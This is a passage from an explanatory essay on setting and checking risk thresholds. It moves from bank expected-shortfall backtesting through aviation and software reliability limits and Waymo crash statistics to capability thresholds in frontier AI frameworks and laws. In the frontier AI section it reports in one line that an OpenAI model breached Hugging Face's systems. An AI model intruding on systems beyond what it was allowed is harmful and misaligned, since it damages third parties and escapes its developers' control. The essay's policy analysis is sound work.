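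The bank first calculates ten-day expected shortfall with all factors moving, then repeats the calculation with only the factors whose horizon is at least 20 days, and so on. If $\mathrm{ES}_j$ is the result at step $j$, $h_j$ the horizon in days and $h_0 = 0$, the total is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(\mathrm{ES}_j\sqrt{\frac{h_j-h_{j-1}}{10}}\right)^{2}}.$$

A position that depends only on a 120-day factor has the same $\mathrm{ES}_j$ at every step, so its total is $\sqrt{12}$ times the ten-day figure, or about 3.46 times. This is the square-root rule again, which assumes that bad periods do not tend to follow one another. Banks must use the rule to scale from ten days to 120, although they may no longer use it to scale from one day to ten.

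The Committee also reduced the benefit that banks can claim from correlations. A bank calculates expected shortfall once with the correlations in its data and once by adding the separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit, then takes the average. Two uncorrelated Gaussian risks of 1 million dollars each come to 1.41 million by the first method and 2 million by the second, so the bank uses 1.71 million. For securitised products such as the ones that ruined UBS's results, the Committee still distrusted banks' models and required a standard formula instead.

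At the same time, the minimum multiplier fell from 3 to 1.5. In the example where volatility in the stress year is three times the usual level, a portfolio of large companies' shares would need 1.5 × 3 × 2.34 = 10.5 calm-year standard deviations of capital, compared with 28 under the 2009 rule. This excludes separate charges, such as the one for default. Capital requirements rise mainly for illiquid positions. The Committee expected large banks' total market-risk capital requirements to rise by a median of 22 per cent, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

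### Scenarios without a probability

Supervisors also began running their own stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a specified event. In the spring of 2009, US regulators tested 19 of the country's largest banks against a recession deeper than forecasters expected. They estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a combined total of about $75 billion in capital. The Federal Reserve has since run such tests regularly.

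A stress-test scenario can combine events that have never been recorded together, and it accounts for correlated losses by applying the same shock to every bank at once. But it includes no estimate of how often the event will happen, so nobody can test it by counting exceptions. How well it protects banks depends on how severe an event the supervisor is willing to imagine. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a severe scenario in which US unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, and two months later the pandemic had pushed the actual rate to nearly 15 per cent.

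The new trading rules also use scenarios. When a risk factor has too few real prices to support a model, the bank must hold capital against a stress scenario at least as prudent as the expected shortfall calculation. If the bank cannot produce a scenario its supervisor accepts, the Basel Committee requires it to use the largest possible loss.

### Why expected shortfall is harder to check

Expected shortfall is hardest to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, which is also when it differs most from value-at-risk. It depends on the size of the very worst losses, which are few and variable. With Gaussian losses and a large sample, estimates from ranked past results are slightly more accurate for the 97.5 per cent expected shortfall than for the 99 per cent value-at-risk, because expected shortfall averages over more days. If losses follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom,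 the relative standard error from 250 days of data is about 29 per cent for expected shortfall and 23 per cent for value-at-risk, so a bank needs about one and a half times as much data to estimate expected shortfall with the same accuracy. If the tail exponent is 2 or less, the variance of the expected shortfall estimate is infinite.

A more theoretical objection came from Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A scoring function $S(x, y)$ gives a penalty for forecasting $x$ when the outcome is $y$. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring function always gives the correct forecast, and no other, the lowest expected penalty. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the penalty. So is value-at-risk at level $p$, with

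$$S(x,y) = (\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\} - p)(x-y).$$

At the 99 per cent level, the scoring rule gives a penalty of 0.01 million for a forecast that is a million dollars too high and 0.99 million for one that is a million too low, so a forecaster does best by forecasting the loss that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded.

Gneiting proved that no such scoring function exists for expected shortfall. Suppose portfolio A loses 10 million dollars on 5 per cent of days, portfolio B loses 20 million on 1.25 per cent of days, and neither loses anything on other days. Both have an expected shortfall of 10 million at 97.5 per cent. If a coin toss decides each day which of the two a bank holds, the worst 2.5 per cent of days consist of 0.625 per cent with a loss of 20 million and 1.875 per cent with a loss of 10 million, which average 12.5 million. But the expected penalty for any forecast under the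 coin toss is the average of its expected penalties under A and B. A scoring function that gives 10 million the lowest expected penalty for each portfolio must therefore also do so for the mixture, although the mixture's expected shortfall is 12.5 million.

Gneiting thought this result challenged the use of expected shortfall as a forecast of risk, and many people concluded that nobody could backtest it. Acerbi and Szekely replied that elicitability matters for choosing between models, not for testing one. A bank with several models can compare their average penalties over the same days and keep the best. A supervisor has to decide whether each bank's model is good enough, and an average penalty can't show that without more information about the distribution. Supervisors had never used value-at-risk's elicitability anyway, because they just counted exceptions.

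They also supplied three tests. One uses the losses $L_t$ on days when they exceed the 97.5 per cent value-at-risk, divided by that day's forecast of expected shortfall:

$$Z = 1 - \frac{1}{250 \times 0.025}\sum_{t\,:\,L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t}\frac{L_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}.$$

If the forecasts are right, $Z$ averages zero and a year contains 6.25 such losses on average. If a year contains nine, and they average 1.2 times the forecast, $Z$ is −0.73. For most tail shapes, an accurate model gives a $Z$ below −0.7 in only about 5 per cent of years, so the supervisor would have reason to look more closely at the model.

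Their simulations also show that a year of data reveals little about the tail. In one, the bank's model assumed nearly Gaussian losses, while the true losses followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. With a false alarm rate of 4.4 per cent, counting exceptions at the 99 per cent level detected the error 12 per cent of the time, as did $Z$. A test that used the bank's whole forecast distribution for each day detected it 49 per cent of the time. When the true standard deviation was also about 70 per cent larger than the model's, all three tests detected the error at least 98 per cent of the time.

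Later work weakened the theoretical objection further. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) showed that a forecaster can evaluate expected shortfall in two steps, first value-at-risk and then the average loss beyond it. *Expected shortfall is jointly elicitable with value-at-risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2016) showed that a scoring function exists for the two measures as a pair. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) proposed counting exceptions at four or more levels between 97.5 and 100 per cent, and found this much better than a count at one level at detecting models that misestimate the tail.

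Regulators still count exceptions, the days when losses exceed one-day value-at-risk. The count needs only a yes or no for each day, and an accurate model produces a known distribution of counts. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) point out that expected shortfall has no equivalent sequence of yes-or-no results. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, banks test only one-day figures, because positions change too much over longer periods. The figure that determines capital also describes a crisis year, so results from an ordinary year could not test it even if positions stayed fixed.

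The three zones therefore remain, with the same boundaries, and the multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2. Banks must also count exceptions for each trading desk, at both 97.5 and 99 per cent, and a desk that fails can no longer use its model. Capital now depends on the expected size of losses beyond the limit, but the compulsory backtest still does not take their size into account.

### Exceptions from 2020 to 2026

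US banks recorded 207 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets, according to Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. An accurate model averages about 0.6 exceptions a quarter. At that rate, it would take more than 300 banks to produce 207 exceptions, and the US rule covers only a few dozen. The exceptions clustered again, as they had in 1998 and 2008. Regulators largely disregarded them because of the emergency. Raising multipliers would have forced banks to find more capital during a crisis, but waiving the increase meant the penalty did not apply in the quarter when the models did worst.

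Banks had 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump's tariff announcements in April. Risk.net called this the highest total since early 2020, though Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* dates the last higher total to 2021. Goldman Sachs had two exceptions, with losses of $153 million and $142 million, and JP Morgan had two, with losses totaling $188 million. JP Morgan's exceptions were its third cluster in a row, and its multiplier rose to 3.5, the value for six exceptions in 250 days. In Europe, *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports two exceptions each at BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank.

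Goldman Sachs had three more exceptions in the first quarter of 2026, the most of any large US bank. These raised its multiplier above 3 for the first time in over a decade, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. An increase requires at least five exceptions in 250 trading days, so at least two earlier ones must also have counted. Both penalties came after the losses and were small compared with the possible error in the estimate, since raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.5 adds a sixth to the value-at-risk part of a bank's capital.

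### Where the new rules apply

These multipliers start at 3 because US banks still calculate capital from value-at-risk and stressed value-at-risk. The Basel Committee planned to replace these measures in 2019, then postponed the change to January 2023. Canada, Japan, China, Switzerland, Hong Kong and Singapore brought versions of the new rules into force between late 2023 and January 2025. Britain plans to start in January 2027 and to apply the rules for banks' own models a year later. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the US rules were still a proposal in May 2026, with no deadline for banks to comply.

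The European Union has applied the rest of the Basel package since January 2025 but has postponed the trading rules by two years. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted three more years of relief from January 2027, so that European banks would not face stricter requirements than US and British ones. The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes the measure as a delay, while The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes it as an adjusted version of the rules, with a multiplier that offsets the extra capital for the banks affected. The measure was to take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states objected within a scrutiny period of up to six months. According to Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, the Commission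 also plans permanent changes, again to match US conditions.

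## Aircraft and self-driving cars: failure rates too low to test

Bank supervisors can count exceptions because they expect two or three in an average year. Aircraft regulators allow each kind of catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. A whole fleet may retire without one, so nobody can check the limit by waiting for failures. Self-driving cars are easier to check because human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark, and driverless cars have now driven enough miles to be compared with it, though not enough to compare death rates.

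### One in a billion

British regulators worked out the aviation limit during the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check that total proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

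$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

Only the accident rate and the one-tenth share attributed to aircraft systems are based on the accident record, and accounts of the rate differ. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a rate that implies four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, which regulators cut to one because a safety target should improve on the past. The number of failure conditions, 100, was a guess, and the training firm Sofema Aviation Services (2024) calls it arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, would have one system-related accident per million hours, equal to the original rate for all causes.

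The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often, up to about once in 10 million hours if they could kill or seriously injure a few people and once in 100,000 hours if they significantly reduce safety margins. It says these numbers are not targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a given failure at the strictest limit has a probability of about 0.1 of happening in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With a hundred different possible failures at that limit, the expected number of accidents in the fleet would be about ten. Some experts want comparable limits for frontier AI, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports doubts about this because there is so little data on past incidents.

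Engineers show that a design meets the limit by calculating the probability from the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure, rather than by fitting a curve to past crashes. If an aircraft has two control channels, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$, provided that the failures are independent. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply, the probability is about $10^{-7}$, or 100 times the limit. The assumption of independence therefore matters as much here as the assumed shape of the tail does for a bank. The FAA also requires, with few exceptions, that no single failure can be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

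The method can also go wrong before anyone calculates a probability, if the manufacturer underrates a failure's severity. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX rated unintended activation of MCAS, a new flight-control function, as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit never applied to it. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and did so before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to have manufacturers document the pilot response times they assume, and the 2024 guidance does so. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors.

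### What failure-free experience proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and that trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

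A thousand flights without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft would need about 342,000 years of continuous flight, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would need about 900 years. A single failure in that time would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 failures in 3 billion hours and lengthen the test by more than half.

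Littlewood and Strigini reached the same order of magnitude with Bayesian statistics, which gives a probability for the next failure instead of a bound on the rate. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours requires a billion hours without failure first. An observer can avoid this requirement only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million essentially has to believe before the test that the system is that reliable.

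### Software

Hardware engineers can avoid the problem by testing components separately, because parts wear out at measurable rates. Software fails when an input exposes a design mistake, not through wear, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure of a flight system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. The average wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

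Some researchers hoped to shorten testing by modeling how the failure rate falls as testers fix bugs, then using the model to predict the rate after further fixes. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. A straight line through the logarithms of the data reaches this level after 23 fixes, if the trend continues for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the last observation. Even then, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last.

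Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

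Other kinds of evidence help less than one might expect. If a development method has produced $n$ sufficiently reliable programs in $n$ attempts, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the probability that the next program will also succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten attempts, the next program still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing, even on the generous assumption that it resembles the earlier ones. Separate teams can write versions of the same program and the output can be decided by vote, but experiments showed that the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification covers every situation the aircraft will meet.

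Certification therefore applies the one-in-a-billion limit to hardware and handles software differently. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA accepts a process called development assurance. The manufacturer writes down every requirement, checks that the requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The process is more rigorous where a failure would be worse, but it does not produce a failure rate. The aviation software standard, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, does not recommend methods for predicting one because nobody could place "confidence" in the results of the available methods. The safety record of modern airliners suggests that the process works well, but this evidence became available only after the aircraft had been flying for years.

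### Self-driving cars and the human record

For self-driving cars, the usual threshold is the crash rate of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The number of miles without a death that would show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence is

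$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. At that speed, the human death rate is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or 270 times the aviation limit for one failure condition, which is why road testing is conceivable at all. Measuring the death rate would take much longer than putting an upper limit on it. An estimate based on $k$ deaths has a 95 per cent margin of error of about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

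Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. With no deaths, the bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. But Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that the other driver caused. With one death, the bound rises to 1.75, well above the human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

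The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same five urban areas. The counts are calculated from the company's published rates and differences. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
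|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Independent researchers found a smaller but still large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower. Its cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 per cent less often and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and gives the overall result by city: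 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The comparison could include only Waymo's cars, because no other company publishes adequate mileage. Self-driving cars are still better documented than most uses of AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases built from news reports cannot give rates, since nobody knows how often people use the systems or what share of incidents gets reported. The database studied in that paper contained 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years. Waymo alone reported 797 crashes to the US government in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

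### How reliable the human benchmark is

Human drivers do not report all their crashes. The US road safety regulator estimates that police never hear of 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property, or of 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Waymo must report far smaller incidents, and in 41 per cent of its reported collisions between vehicles or with fixed objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by more than one mile per hour. The company therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. It does not correct the human rate for serious injuries, which probably biases that comparison slightly against Waymo. However, it also leaves crashes out of its own serious-injury count if it could not get the police report in time, which biases the comparison in its favour.

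Teoh and colleagues corrected Waymo's side of the comparison instead. They read the reports of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 22 per cent were at least possibly worth reporting. This test is subjective, and the result depends on it. If they had counted 50 per cent more Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 52 per cent instead of 68.

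Both comparisons also leave out freeways, so neither measures safety there. Waymo carried no driverless passengers on freeways in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, and 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Crash rates also vary between cities. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a car with a rate of 0.2 would have twice the human rate in Phoenix but about half of it in San Francisco. Waymo gives more weight to crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, whereas Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. That may be one reason why Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes,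 although the outcomes and the years also differ.

The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Infobae reports the criticism that comparing Waymo's cars with them mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to be hurt in a crash.

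These objections could change the size of the reduction considerably, but they are unlikely to reverse it for serious injuries. Three crashes are statistically consistent with a long-run average of up to 8.8 over the same distance, so the human figure of 58 would have to be more than six times too high for the reduction to disappear.

### Updates and shared faults

Waymo kept changing its software over the 271 million miles. Strictly, each update restarts the count, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave about repairs. Waymo added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If one version of the software had driven them all without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.06 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.21. Three months are therefore enough to check a new version for serious injuries. For deaths, the upper bound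 would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

Miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence about the current one if updates are small and mostly improvements, but whether they are is an engineering judgement that the mileage cannot confirm. Waymo decides whether a new version is ready using a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests and analysis, rather than crash statistics, which it uses as a later check. In aviation, development assurance has the same role as the safety case.

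Human drivers make their mistakes separately, so the number of crashes in a city changes little from one week to the next. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars share their software, so one fault can affect many of them at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city, which showed that their failures are correlated. If a faulty update caused one car in a hundred to crash seriously on the same day, there would be 40 serious crashes, compared with three in the whole record so far. The intervals in the table assume that crashes are independent, so they leave out this possibility. A good average over several years is weak evidence about the risk of such an event, just as banks could learn little from quiet years about the risk of a crisis like 1998 or 2008.

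### Estimating crashes from near misses

Because crashes are rare, some traffic engineers use extreme value theory to estimate their frequency from near misses. They first measure how close two vehicles came. At a junction, this can be the time gap between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. They treat smaller gaps as more extreme, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the gaps below some cut-off, and extend the curve to a gap of zero, which is a crash.

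Suppose the cut-off is 1.5 seconds. A crash is then a value 1.5 seconds beyond the cut-off, and the formula for excesses gives

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{near miss}) = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{1.5}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

With a scale $\beta$ of 0.3 seconds and a shape parameter $\xi$ of −0.1, this is $0.5^{10}$, or about one crash per 1,000 near misses. If $\xi$ is 0, it is $e^{-5}$, or about one in 150. If $\xi$ is −0.2, the distribution ends exactly at zero, so crashes never happen. With 100 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.09, so it would be hard to distinguish these three cases.

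Tests against real crashes have given mixed results. *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) applied the method to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. At 7 of 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from the historical crash count. Those intervals are wide because each junction has few crashes, so agreement at just over half the junctions is modest support. The method's main attraction is that it needs less observation time. In the paper's simulation, three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash records.

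In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017), Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared two measures of how close a car comes to a collision: the time left before it and the braking needed to avoid it. They reached different conclusions about safety with each. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) used extreme value theory to check the near misses from a large US study that recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors. They found signs of strong selection bias in the rear-end cases, where the near misses differed from the crashes in more than severity.

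Serious crashes may have different causes from near misses, just as the worst floods in the Dutch records may come from a different type of storm. A driver who brakes late has many near misses and an occasional crash, so a curve fitted to the near misses can be extended to the crashes. This may not work if the driver never sees the other car and so does not brake at all. Self-driving software may fail in this second way more often, for instance when it does not detect an object, and the car may drive normally until the moment of impact. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that specific combinations of events cause software failures, with no gradually rising stress to give warning. Waymo's record cannot show how well the method works for its cars, because three serious crashes would be consistent with any prediction between 0.6 and 8.8.

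## Frontier AI: thresholds in company frameworks and laws

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both crash often enough to count, but nobody has a similar count of the worst harms that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) might cause, such as helping a small group make a biological weapon. The companies that build these models have therefore mostly written capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards and serve as a proxy for a risk threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Several of the frameworks and laws quantify the severity of the harm, but none quantifies its probability.

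### Numbers for severity, words for probability

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it gave no figure for an acceptable level.

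Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version in effect since July lists capabilities that call for stronger protection. One is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model has such a capability make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to following this standard unilaterally.

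OpenAI has two frameworks that define severe harm differently. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds, High for a model that could amplify existing routes to such harm and Critical for one that could open new routes. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

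Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels", such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's framework of February 2025 required the company to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had described. Neither framework gave a figure for severity or probability. xAI published numerical acceptance criteria in August 2025, but they were pass marks in tests. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to lie on fewer than half the questions in a test of honesty. If a model answers one in 20 such restricted questions, and the answers are independent, 64 per cent of people who ask 20 questions will get at least one answer. To turn that rate into a probability of harm, xAI would need to know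 who is asking and what they could do with the answer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned the release of models that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely.

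Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each developer that signs must define its own risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must define these tiers in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of risk. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable.

| Document | Severity | In place of a probability |
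|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Threats to human existence or to global stability | Users not "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Risk within "acceptable levels" |
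| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" |
| EU code of practice | No figure | The developer's own acceptance criteria |

The differences in severity would matter a great deal if anyone added a probability. If deaths from AI incidents followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1, an incident with more than 50 deaths would be 100 times as likely as one with more than 5,000. A limit of one in 10,000 a year on the smaller harm would then be equivalent to a limit of one in a million a year on the larger. With an exponent of 0.5, the equivalent limit on the larger harm would be one in 100,000 a year. Nobody has the data to determine whether a power law applies or, if it does, what the exponent is.

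### Two triggers in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, citing internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, partly because another of its models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

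Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out is cautious and requires no estimate of harm, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough to rule it out. If a model fails 300 attempts to break into a system, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate is below about 1 per cent. But if the rate is 1 per cent, an attacker who can run the model 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

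Anthropic's trigger for automated research is more precise. It applies if the company observes AI capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant AI help, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference. The policy defines the doubled rate as two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by $9^2 = 81$.

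In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the example above, an acceleration of 1.97 instead of 2 gives a factor of 76 instead of 81, and no measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish the two reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

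A capability threshold can be far from a risk threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, yet finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An early warning should come before the danger, but without a probability attached, nobody can tell whether this one corresponds to a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

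### From a tolerated harm to a capability trigger

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first chooses a risk threshold, such as the most that a model may increase the probability of a given amount of damage. It then builds a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions depend mainly on the capability threshold, because testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting harm. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures power plants need.

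The authors see several advantages in setting a limit in deaths or dollars over choosing the capability directly. Companies had mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, which can make a threshold too strict if few people want to misuse the model or society has other defences. This limit also lets companies apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that safety spending goes where it reduces the most risk. And a company that has fixed its limit in advance will find it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

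A made-up example shows the calculation. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. The added probability is roughly

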